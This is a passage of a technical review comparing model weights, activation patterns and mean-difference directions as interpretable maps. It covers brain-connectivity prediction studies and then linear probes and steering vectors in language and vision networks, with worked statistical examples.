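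| Lasso | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Random forest | 0.20 | (no weights) | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Separate tests (ICC of the test statistics) | | | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The raw weights were unreliable in every model, and for personality and mental health their ICC never exceeded 0.09. A measure of feature importance for the random forest, based on shuffling features, was no more reliable, with an ICC of 0.01 for cognition. The forest could use at most 1,500 of the 87,571 connections, and its selection was partly random.

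Larger samples made every kind of map more reliable. When kernel ridge regression predicted cognition, the patterns from a sample of 200 were more reliable than the weights from 2,630, and the patterns from 1,000 were more reliable than separate tests on 2,630. At a sample size of 400, the results agree with the low reliability that Tian and Zalesky found. It is unclear whether these smaller sample sizes count both halves together, as the methods section implies, or only one half, as in the discussion.

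Separate tests would need about 5,700 children per half to reach an ICC of 0.75 for cognition, and the kernel ridge weights would need about 41,000. These rough projections assume that the variance of the sampling error is inversely proportional to the number of children. The figure of 41,000 is especially uncertain because researchers would choose a different penalty with that much data.

Tian and Zalesky had also found that dividing the brain into more regions made predictions more accurate but maps less reliable. Chen and colleagues don't dispute this result, but they show that accuracy and reliability don't always trade off. Across the 36 measures, scores that were easier to predict also had more reliable maps. For kernel ridge regression, the correlation between accuracy and ICC was 0.78 for patterns and 0.97 for weights. One would expect this if accuracy and reliability both depend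 mainly on how strong the signal is relative to sampling error. Across models, the two had no clear relation. For example, linear ridge regression predicted cognition better than kernel ridge regression, but its patterns were less reliable.

### Why patterns were more reliable than separate tests

Chen and colleagues were somewhat surprised that activation patterns were more reliable than separate tests. In the two-channel case, the pattern of an unpenalized least-squares model was the covariance of each feature with the target. The same is true here, because an unpenalized model with 87,571 connections could reproduce the scores of 2,630 children exactly. Apart from differences in scale between connections, any gain in reliability must therefore come from the penalty.

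An L2 penalty shrinks some directions more than others. It largely preserves the directions in which the connections vary most and suppresses those in which they vary little. With a very strong penalty, the pattern becomes the covariance map multiplied once more by the data covariance Σₓ, which emphasizes the high-variance directions even further. This uneven shrinkage is a more likely reason for the result than the paper's explanation, which is that a penalty makes predictions more reliable than the measured scores by pulling them toward the average. Pulling all predictions toward the average by the same factor would only rescale the map.

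This can make a map more reliable and less correct at the same time. Take an invented study with 1,000 connections and 2,600 children, in which the connections have a variance of 100 along one direction, perhaps because of head movement, and a variance of 1 in every other direction. The score has variance 1. Its true covariances with the connections have a squared length of 0.40, of which 0.16 lies along the movement direction. If the maps average zero across connections, the results are approximately:

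| | ICC | Similarity of the average map to the true covariances | Similarity of a single map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance map | 0.49 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Pattern with a very strong L2 penalty | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

A researcher who chose the more reliable map would choose the worse one. Nobody knows whether this happened with the real children, because the true covariances are unknown, but Chen and colleagues suggest that kernel ridge regression may have produced patterns that were more reliable but had a larger systematic error.

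### Reliability is necessary but not sufficient

Chen and colleagues prove that a map can be reliable and still wrong. Let f be the true map, f_S the map estimated from a sample S, and m the average of f_S over all possible samples. The error of one map is

f − f_S = (f − m) − (f_S − m).

Squaring this and averaging over samples gives three terms. The cross term vanishes because f_S − m averages zero, which leaves

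E‖f − f_S‖² = ‖f − m‖² + E‖f_S − m‖².

The first term is the bias, the error that remains after averaging over unlimited samples. The second is the variance, which measures how much the map changes from sample to sample. A small total error requires both to be small, so low variance alone is not enough. The proof assumes only that a true map exists and is the same for every sample, and that squared distance is the right measure of error. It doesn't require a linear model, and f can be δ, g or the coefficients that generate the score.

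Their example of a reliable but wrong map is one where the penalty is so strong that every weight is zero. A strong L2 penalty reduces the variance in the proof by shrinking the whole map. Shrinking both maps by the same factor doesn't change the ICC, though, because the ICC compares the variance with the map's own spread.

A similar limit holds for the ICC itself. If the sampling error is unrelated to the true map, the correlation between an estimated map and the true one is about

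√ICC × (correlation of the average map with the true one).

This is close to Kia's split of map quality into reproducibility and representativeness. Since the second factor can't exceed 1, the ICC limits how strongly a map can correlate with the truth. For cognition, the limit is about 0.87 for the kernel ridge patterns. For the weights, it is about 0.40 with kernel ridge regression, 0.28 with linear ridge regression and 0.14 with the Lasso. These limits hold whatever the truth is, so a researcher can reject the weight maps from such a study without knowing which connections matter. A high ICC, however, doesn't guarantee that a map is close to the truth.

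### What prediction accuracy adds

Reliability can't detect bias, but prediction accuracy might. Chen and colleagues derive a link between the two for linear models. Suppose that the score is y = xᵀw* + ε, where the noise ε is independent of the connections x and all variables average zero. If a model has the weights w, its prediction error for a new child is xᵀ(w* − w) + ε. Writing Δ for w* − w, squaring and averaging gives

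expected squared error = Var(ε) + E[ΔᵀΣₓΔ].

The noise in the score sets a minimum prediction error, and errors in the weights add to it. If the connections are independent and have variance 1, this added error equals the squared error of the weight map, so a more accurate model has a better map on average. Otherwise, Σₓ multiplies the squared error in each direction by the variance of the data in that direction. For activation patterns before division by the output's variance, the squared error of the map is ΔᵀΣₓ²Δ, which multiplies the squared error in each direction by the square of that variance.

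An example with two nearly identical connections shows how this affects the weights. Suppose both have variance 1, their correlation is 0.98, and only the first generates the score, so that w* = (1, 0). If a model uses only the second, with weights (0, 1), the squared error of its weight map is 2, which equals the sum of the two maps' squared lengths. But its squared prediction error rises by only 0.04, and the squared error of its activation pattern is 0.0008. Cross-validation can hardly distinguish the two models, so small differences between samples decide which connection gets the weight. Brain connections overlap heavily, which would explain why the weights were so unstable while the predictions and patterns were not.

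The link depends on several assumptions:

- The relation between connections and scores is linear.
- New children come from the same population as the training sample.
- The result is an average over all possible training samples, so it need not hold for any particular one.
- For patterns, the covariance matrix of the sample is close to the true one.

The last assumption is doubtful here because a sample of 2,630 children can show variation in at most 2,629 directions, far fewer than the 87,571 connections. Chen and colleagues mention bias, the role of the covariance, nonlinearity and limited data as reasons why the more accurate model did not always have the more reliable patterns.

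The choice of what to treat as the truth matters even more. Chen and colleagues give an example much like the heartbeat example, in which one connection equals the score minus head movement and the other equals head movement alone. Their sum predicts the score perfectly. The equation holds, since w* is (1, 1) and the weight error is zero, but the weights don't match g because the second connection is a suppressor.

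The activation pattern gives the second connection a value of zero if movement and the score are unrelated. But if children who move more in the scanner also get lower scores, the second connection has a real negative covariance with the score at every site. An activation pattern will include it, the results from the two halves will match, and the connection may help predict new children's scores. The map would pass both checks, but a researcher could easily misread it as a finding about brain function.

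Comparing related outcomes doesn't solve this problem either. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2022) compared activation patterns for different measures in 1,858 children from the same study. For pairs of cognitive measures, 74 percent of the blocks of connections between brain networks had the same sign, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This agreement is evidence that the patterns aren't just sampling error. But head movement could also produce this agreement if movement is related to cognitive performance in general.

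### Patterns do not show what a model uses

A different objection, from Mauri and colleagues, is that two models have the same activation pattern whenever they make the same predictions, even if they use different parts of the brain. The pattern comes from regressing each feature on the model's predictions ŷ, so the weights affect it only through ŷ.

They tested this by predicting age from brain scans of 2,600 adults. They restricted one linear model to a box around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain, and a second model to one hemisphere. Both models' average errors were within 6 percent of a whole-brain model's. Their activation patterns looked nearly the same, and both marked large areas that the models never used.

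This shows that activation patterns cannot reveal which parts of an image a model relies on. If an artifact corrupted the ignored hemisphere, the second model's predictions would not change, but we could tell that only from the weights, not from the pattern. The same limitation applies to the children's data, where Chen and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the activation patterns of their four kinds of model. The patterns could correlate this strongly even if the models used largely different connections, as long as their predictions were similar.

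The experiment is consistent with using patterns to show where the data differ. Both hemispheres change with age, and the pattern of the one-hemisphere model correctly showed this. The pattern also looked much like g, which Mauri and colleagues estimate by fitting a line to each voxel's intensity against age. They consider g the right map for human interpretation, and estimating it requires only two numbers per voxel. The weights Σ⁻¹g changed much more than g with the size of the training set, because Mauri and colleagues' method fits a more detailed model of the noise when it has more data. That noise included differences in overall image brightness, which affected the weights although they contain no information about aging.

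Accurate predictions were important for this result. A feature's covariance with the predictions differs from its covariance with the true target by Cov(x_j, y − ŷ), which can't be larger than the feature's standard deviation times that of the prediction error. If a model predicts age almost perfectly, its pattern must be close to the real age differences, even in areas to which it gives no weight. With an accuracy of 0.25, the best result for cognition in the children, the standard deviation of the error is at least 97 percent of that of the scores. The limit is then so loose that two equally accurate models could have very different patterns.

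### Predicting from discarded connections

Many brain researchers test each connection separately, give a model only those most strongly related to the outcome, and interpret the selected connections as the network behind that outcome. *Feature selection leads to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers* (Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) examines the connections this procedure discards, using four datasets with 12,200 participants and 13 outcomes, including age, sex, cognitive abilities and psychiatric symptoms.

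Within each training set, the researchers ranked the connections between 268 brain regions by how strongly they correlated with the outcome. They then divided the ranking into ten non-overlapping groups and trained a separate model on each. A conventional analysis would use roughly the first group and discard the rest.

In a dataset of 1,291 young people from Philadelphia, the first group predicted executive function, the ability to plan and control one's behavior, with a correlation of 0.33. The correlation was 0.32 for the second group and 0.31 for the sixth. The Philadelphia models were also predictive in 428 young people from another study, with correlations of 0.14 for the first group and 0.13 for the ninth.

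The maps differed far more between groups than the accuracies did. The researchers summarized each model by how much each pair of brain networks contributed to it. On average, one group's summary explained 13 percent of the variance in another's. For executive function in Philadelphia, the first group's summary explained 0.5 percent of the variance in the third's, so two researchers who each saw only one of these models would have described different networks.

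Overlap between connections can explain how weak ones predict so well, as Adkinson and colleagues point out. If each of many connections has a correlation r with the outcome and a correlation ρ with every other connection in its group, the correlation of their sum with the outcome approaches r/√ρ. (This assumes that the researcher has reversed the signs of connections that correlate negatively with the outcome.) Suppose the connections in a top group have r = 0.10 and ρ = 0.10, and those in a lower group have r = 0.05 and ρ = 0.025. Both sums then have a correlation of about 0.32 with the outcome, because the weaker connections in the lower group overlap less.

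Two other results fit this explanation. Accuracy fell more steadily from the first group to the last when the researchers measured connections by partial correlation, which removes the activity that two regions share with others. It also fell steadily when they used maps of the brain's physical wiring, made from a different kind of scan.

Ridge regression, which doesn't need a preselection, gave less extreme results. Accuracy declined from group to group, and the first group alone did better than all the connections combined. But at the level of brain networks, the activation pattern of a single group typically explained less than 40 percent of the variance in the full model's pattern. In two thirds of the comparisons, a later group matched the full model best. Selection therefore improved prediction but made the activation pattern less representative of all the connections.

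Confounds may also explain some of the lower groups' predictive power. Adkinson and colleagues acknowledge that weak connections may be more prone to pick them up, although some lower groups still predicted significantly after the researchers controlled for age, sex, head movement and social background. Many of the models also predicted poorly in absolute terms. In the dataset of 428 young people, the fifth group's predictions had a correlation of 0.16 with executive function, slightly more than the first group's 0.14. But the fifth group's squared error was larger than that from predicting the average score for everyone, so its model ranked people slightly better than chance but did not estimate their scores well.

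Adkinson and colleagues suggest a medical use for the discarded connections. Magnetic stimulation from outside the skull does not easily reach deep brain regions, so a doctor might look for a more accessible target among lower-ranked connections that predict a symptom equally well. But they caution that a connection may predict a symptom without helping to cause it.

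## Linear probes on the activations of language and vision models

The same question about weights arises for artificial neural networks as for brain recordings. As a network processes a text or an image, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The language model Llama-2-7B, for example, produces 4,096 of them per layer for every word or part of a word. A probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on these activations to detect a concept, such as a car in an image.

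Researchers often treat the probe's weight vector as the direction in which the network represents the concept, called a concept activation vector in vision research. They may add it to the activations to change what a model writes (steering), or train a network to stop responding to it. These uses need the right direction, not just good classification. In the heartbeat example, the signal appears only in channel 1, but the weights are 1 and −1. Adding these weights to insert the signal would also lower channel 2, which the real signal never does.

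In a network, researchers can also change the activations along a direction and observe the effect on the output, which is rarely possible in a brain. The activations lie between the input and the output, so researchers can compare a probe with two ground truths: how the activations differ when the concept is present, and which direction the network uses to produce its output.

### Weights, patterns and mean differences in 150 probes

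In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) compared probe weights with the difference between class means. Two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each answered questions from 25 kinds of reasoning task, once step by step and once directly. The researchers copied single hidden states (the activations of one layer at one position) from the step-by-step solution into the direct run and recorded whether the model then answered correctly.

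The researchers trained linear probes to predict, from a hidden state alone, whether copying that state would work. They fitted a logistic regression with an L2 penalty for each task at each of three layers in each model, 150 probes in all. On held-out questions, the probes gave a state that was copied successfully a higher score than one that was not about 84 percent of the time for Llama and 80 percent for Qwen.

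| Median cosine similarity | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activation pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Activation pattern and mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights from different training sets | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Patterns, or mean differences, from different training sets | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the first row, the weights point in a very different direction from the pattern. The angle between them is 73 degrees, although the cosine of 0.30 is far above chance with thousands of activations.

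The agreement in the second row follows largely from the algebra, as it did for LDA and least squares. An unpenalized logistic regression is fully trained when its predicted probabilities have the same covariance with every activation as the labels do. If the probabilities rise roughly in proportion to the probe's score, the activation pattern must be roughly proportional to the mean difference. With a weak penalty and enough data, the two would agree even if the researchers had assigned the labels at random, so the 0.99 doesn't confirm that either vector represents the concept.

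The last two rows compare the least similar pair among five versions of each probe. Any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions, which makes all the vectors look too stable, a problem Tian and Zalesky warn about. If the sampling errors behave like averages over questions, a cosine of 0.82 would fall to roughly 0.3 for probes that shared no training questions, while 0.99 would fall only to about 0.96.

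### Why every concept was separable

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier. Each probe used 50 images with the object and 50 without it. Unpenalized logistic regression classified every training image correctly for all 148 objects.

This is not evidence that the network represents these objects. Each of the 100 training images places only one constraint on the weights, and there are far more than 100 weights, so a probe could almost always fit even random labels.

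Accuracy on new images, which averaged 81 percent, is better evidence. But a probe can reach high accuracy by detecting things that tend to appear with the object, such as roads with cars. To test this, the researchers collected 50 images that the horse probe had wrongly marked as containing a horse. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without a horse, and did the same for the other objects. None of the second probes' training images contained the object, yet these probes detected it with 74 percent accuracy, and their weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with those of the original probes.

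Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that the original probes rely heavily on such correlations, but this test can't show that, because a perfect probe could give the same result. Suppose the data follow the two-class model and the horse probe has the ideal weights w. Some images without a horse will score high by chance, and their average differs from that of the other images by a multiple of Σw. An LDA probe trained on these false positives multiplies that difference by the inverse covariance, which gives a multiple of w. The second probe learns about horses indirectly, because the first probe selected its training images.

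### Tests with new backgrounds

In a more direct test in the same paper, the researchers replaced the background of each test image with a random image that did not contain the object. A probe that relies on roads to detect cars should then fail. The researchers also measured how much of a probe's positive evidence came from inside the object's outline.

They compared logistic regression and the mean difference with a segmentation probe, which learns from outlines of the object to predict where it is in the image. Each probe had a second version that used the same weights at every position in the image.

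| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Evidence inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83% | 55% | 16% |
| Mean difference | 80% | 54% | 14% |
| Segmentation | 63% | 59% | 23% |
| Logistic regression, same weights everywhere | 85% | 57% | 19% |
| Mean difference, same weights everywhere | 82% | 54% | 16% |
| Segmentation, same weights everywhere | 73% | 61% | 23% |

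Chance is 50 percent, so no probe did well with new backgrounds. The segmentation probes did best, although they were the least accurate on ordinary images. They trained on the outlines, which explains their lead in the last column but not their lead with new backgrounds. Using the same weights everywhere helped too, probably because an object can appear anywhere in a photograph. Pasting an object onto a random background makes an unnatural image, which may have lowered all the scores.

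The mean difference did worst on both tests of alignment. With 10 training images, it pointed in almost the same direction as the logistic regression weights, as expected when features far outnumber cases. With 50, the two directions were less similar. More training images improved the accuracy of the classifiers but not of the mean difference.

Suppose 90 percent of images with cars contain a road, compared with 10 percent of images without cars. One feature is 1 if the image contains a road and 0 otherwise. Another detects cars, with a class difference of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The mean difference gives the road feature 0.8 times the weight of the car feature, however many images there are. If the noise is independent, the ideal LDA weights give it only 0.09 times the weight, because the car feature is much more reliable. The mean difference correctly reflects that images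 with cars contain more roads, but it isn't a good direction for the concept of a car.

### Concepts inserted into images

The ranking reversed in *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), where the researchers inserted the concept themselves. They added timestamps to photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated images of artificial birds with particular parts. They defined the true direction for each image as its activations with the concept minus its activations without it.

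In every convolutional layer of the image network VGG16, the mean difference had a higher cosine similarity with this true signal than the weights of an SVM did, but the SVM separated the two kinds of image better. The mean difference's higher similarity is also nearly guaranteed. If the inserted concept is unrelated to the rest of the image, the average change in the activations equals the difference between the class means, apart from sampling error.

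The researchers also ran a less circular test of whether the directions are useful. They retrained networks so that the output would no longer respond to changes along the direction found for the timestamp. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the network's evidence fell from 62 to 26 percent with the mean difference, but only to 55 percent with the SVM weights. In two other networks, it fell by at most 3 percentage points with either direction.

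These results are compatible with those of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues. Inserting a timestamp is like assigning stimuli at random in a brain experiment, so any average difference in the activations is an effect of the timestamp. But cars and roads appear together in photographs, so the mean difference for cars also includes the effect of roads. The mean difference is therefore a good estimate of a concept's effect on the activations only if the two sets of images don't differ in other ways.

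### Separate directions for writing and reading

In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) look for two directions for each concept. The encoding direction is how the activations change when the concept gets stronger, and the decoding direction is the set of weights used to estimate its strength from them. In the heartbeat example, these are (1, 0) and (1, −1).

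They tested their method on simulated image patches with known directions. Each patch contained one of three concepts, and its activations were the sum of the three encoding directions s₁, s₂ and s₃, each multiplied by the strength of its concept, plus disturbances. A concept's strength varied at random between 2.75 and 5 if the concept was present and between 0 and 2.25 if it was absent.

Even with the true strengths, the activation pattern missed the encoding directions because no patch contains more than one of the concepts. With the ranges above and equally common concepts, the pattern for the first concept is s₁ − 0.4s₂ − 0.4s₃, and the mean difference points along s₁ − 0.5s₂ − 0.5s₃. If the three directions are at right angles, their cosine similarities with s₁ are 0.87 for the pattern and 0.82 for the mean difference, and more data would not improve them.

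Doumanoglou and colleagues solve this by computing the pattern only from patches that contain the concept. The other two concepts are absent from these patches, so their strengths no longer depend on the first concept's strength, and the pattern matches s₁. The full method, which learns both directions without labels, also recovered the true encoding directions.

The true directions are unknown in real networks, so the researchers used an indirect check. They repeatedly altered images to increase a decoding direction's output and tracked how the activations moved. About 90 percent of the estimated encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement. This shows that the two directions in a pair are consistent with each other, but it doesn't show that they represent the concept a person would name.

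### Changing activations along a direction

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested directly whether a network uses the direction a probe finds. Their probes were regressions, not classifiers. One set predicted the birth years of 8,000 people from the activations of Llama-2-7B as it completed a sentence about when each person was born.

The researchers took the model's activations for a person born in, say, the 1920s and replaced the component along the probe's direction with that of a person born in the 1980s. If the model uses this direction for birth years, its prediction should move toward the 1980s. For comparison, they searched for the direction that made such swaps work best, regardless of how well it predicted the year.

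| Direction | Error in reading the year | Error after the swap | Angle to the direction optimized for swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Optimized for swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

Both errors are mean squared errors, the first for birth years scaled to a variance of 1 and the second in decades. The least-squares probe predicted the year best, but swaps along its direction had no effect, as the error was 13.7 with or without them.

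To see why, express the activations in principal components, which are uncorrelated directions. The weight along each one is then

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where λ is the strength of the L2 penalty and n the number of cases. Take an invented direction that has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no relation to birth year. With 8,000 cases, its chance covariance with the scaled year is typically about 0.0001. Dividing by its variance, also 0.0001, gives a weight of about 1.1. A direction with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the year gets a weight of only 0.25. At λ = 10,000, the penalty in the table, the first weight almost disappears, while the second is still 0.19.

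Testing on held-out people revealed the problem with the least-squares probe in Llama, where its error in reading the year rose from 0.05 to 0.38. Held-out data did not reveal the problem in a small network that predicts sequences of symbols. There, the least-squares probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error on held-out sequences, so cross-validation would have wrongly chosen it, even though changing the activations along its direction had almost no effect.

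The swaps test the two directions somewhat unequally, because they use only values that occur naturally. In Llama, activations vary about 14 times as much along the ridge direction as along the least-squares direction, so a typical swap is also about 14 times as large. Larger changes along the least-squares direction might have had some effect, but they would have produced activations that the network never encounters. Emneby and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such changes can activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use.

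Ridge regression worked best with a moderate penalty, which the researchers chose by testing swaps. In Llama, very strong penalties made the swaps less effective. Such penalties turn the weights toward the covariance with the target, which is the equivalent of the mean difference for a continuous target. This direction was therefore not the best one either. Emneby and colleagues leave the same test for logistic probes to future work.

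Any large push can change a network's output, so intervention tests need controls. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered a language model along a direction related to whether its answers were correct. It derived the direction from 200 questions and tested it on 617 others. The results differed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest push one way and the strongest push the other way. The difference was less than 1 point for a random direction and for one perpendicular to the learned direction.

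A network can also represent a concept without using it for a particular output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which internal features of the language model Gemma-2-2B contributed to a probe's score for toxic text and which contributed to the next word. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe lowered its average score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next word. The next word stayed the same partly because the researchers had excluded from this group every feature they had traced to it. Removing the features that contributed to both changed the next word in 38 percent of cases. The probe-only features might still affect later words.

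### When the mean difference fails to steer

*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for steering along the mean difference δ. It assumes that the network computes a concept's score from the activations using unknown weights w, and that the average score is higher when the concept is present, so wᵀδ is positive. Adding δ to the activations then always raises the score. For any other direction, some w that meets the assumption would leave the score unchanged or lower it.

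The theorem shows that the mean difference is the safest choice for someone who knows nothing about w. It isn't necessarily the best choice for a given network, where wᵀδ may be positive but tiny. The theorem also assumes that the network reads the concept linearly, and it doesn't rule out side effects from other differences between the two classes.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering with mean differences on 36 sets of questions about the behavior and personality of an AI assistant, using Llama 2 7B Chat. The effect varied from one question to the next and was unreliable for many behaviors. Earlier studies that Braun cites found that steering can even push some answers in the opposite direction to the one intended.

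Braun found that steering tends to work when the two classes are well separated along the mean difference and the individual pairs of examples differ in similar directions. A mean difference exists for any data, even if it resembles few of the individual differences. If many differences have the same length and an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.1, their average cosine similarity with the mean is about √0.1 = 0.32. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to capture how the model represents a behavior.

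Braun also compared seven kinds of prompt for collecting the examples. The prompts produced clearly different directions for the same behavior, but the directions steered about equally well. Successful steering is therefore evidence that a direction affects the behavior, but not that it is the only direction for the concept.

A direction that separates classes well may still steer a model poorly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B handles conflicting instructions, such as a request for plain text and another for JSON. The direction that separated the cases best had a steering score of only 0.156, compared with 0.530 for the average of four logistic regression probes, each trained on a different conflict. The paper calls the best-separating direction "IID mass-mean", a term Marks and Tegmark used earlier for the mean difference multiplied by the inverse covariance,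 which gives the LDA weights. If the paper uses the term in the same way, the direction that steered poorly was the classifier's weights, not the plain mean difference. Researchers should also read the steered text, because one setting in the study scored 0.276 even though 98 percent of its outputs were repetition loops.

Mehrafarin and Konstas obtained much larger effects with a separate direction for each question. They computed it by subtracting half the average of the question's unsuccessful states from the average of its successful states, then turned the final hidden state of the direct run to point in that direction. Accuracy rose from 46 to 85 percent in Llama and from 52 to 86 percent in Qwen. When they averaged these directions over all questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46 percent in Llama and fell to 50 percent in Qwen.

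This comparison does not isolate the effect of the mean difference. The two averages for a question are very similar, with a cosine of 0.89 in Llama. If they have the same length, subtracting half of the other average from the successful one leaves a vector much closer to the successful average (cosine 0.93) than to the full difference (0.59). The intervention also replaces the direction of the whole state, and the researchers needed the correct answers to select the successful states. The large gain may therefore come mostly from information about the particular question, which an average over the task removes. Adding the task's mean difference to the existing state would preserve that information and be a fairer test.
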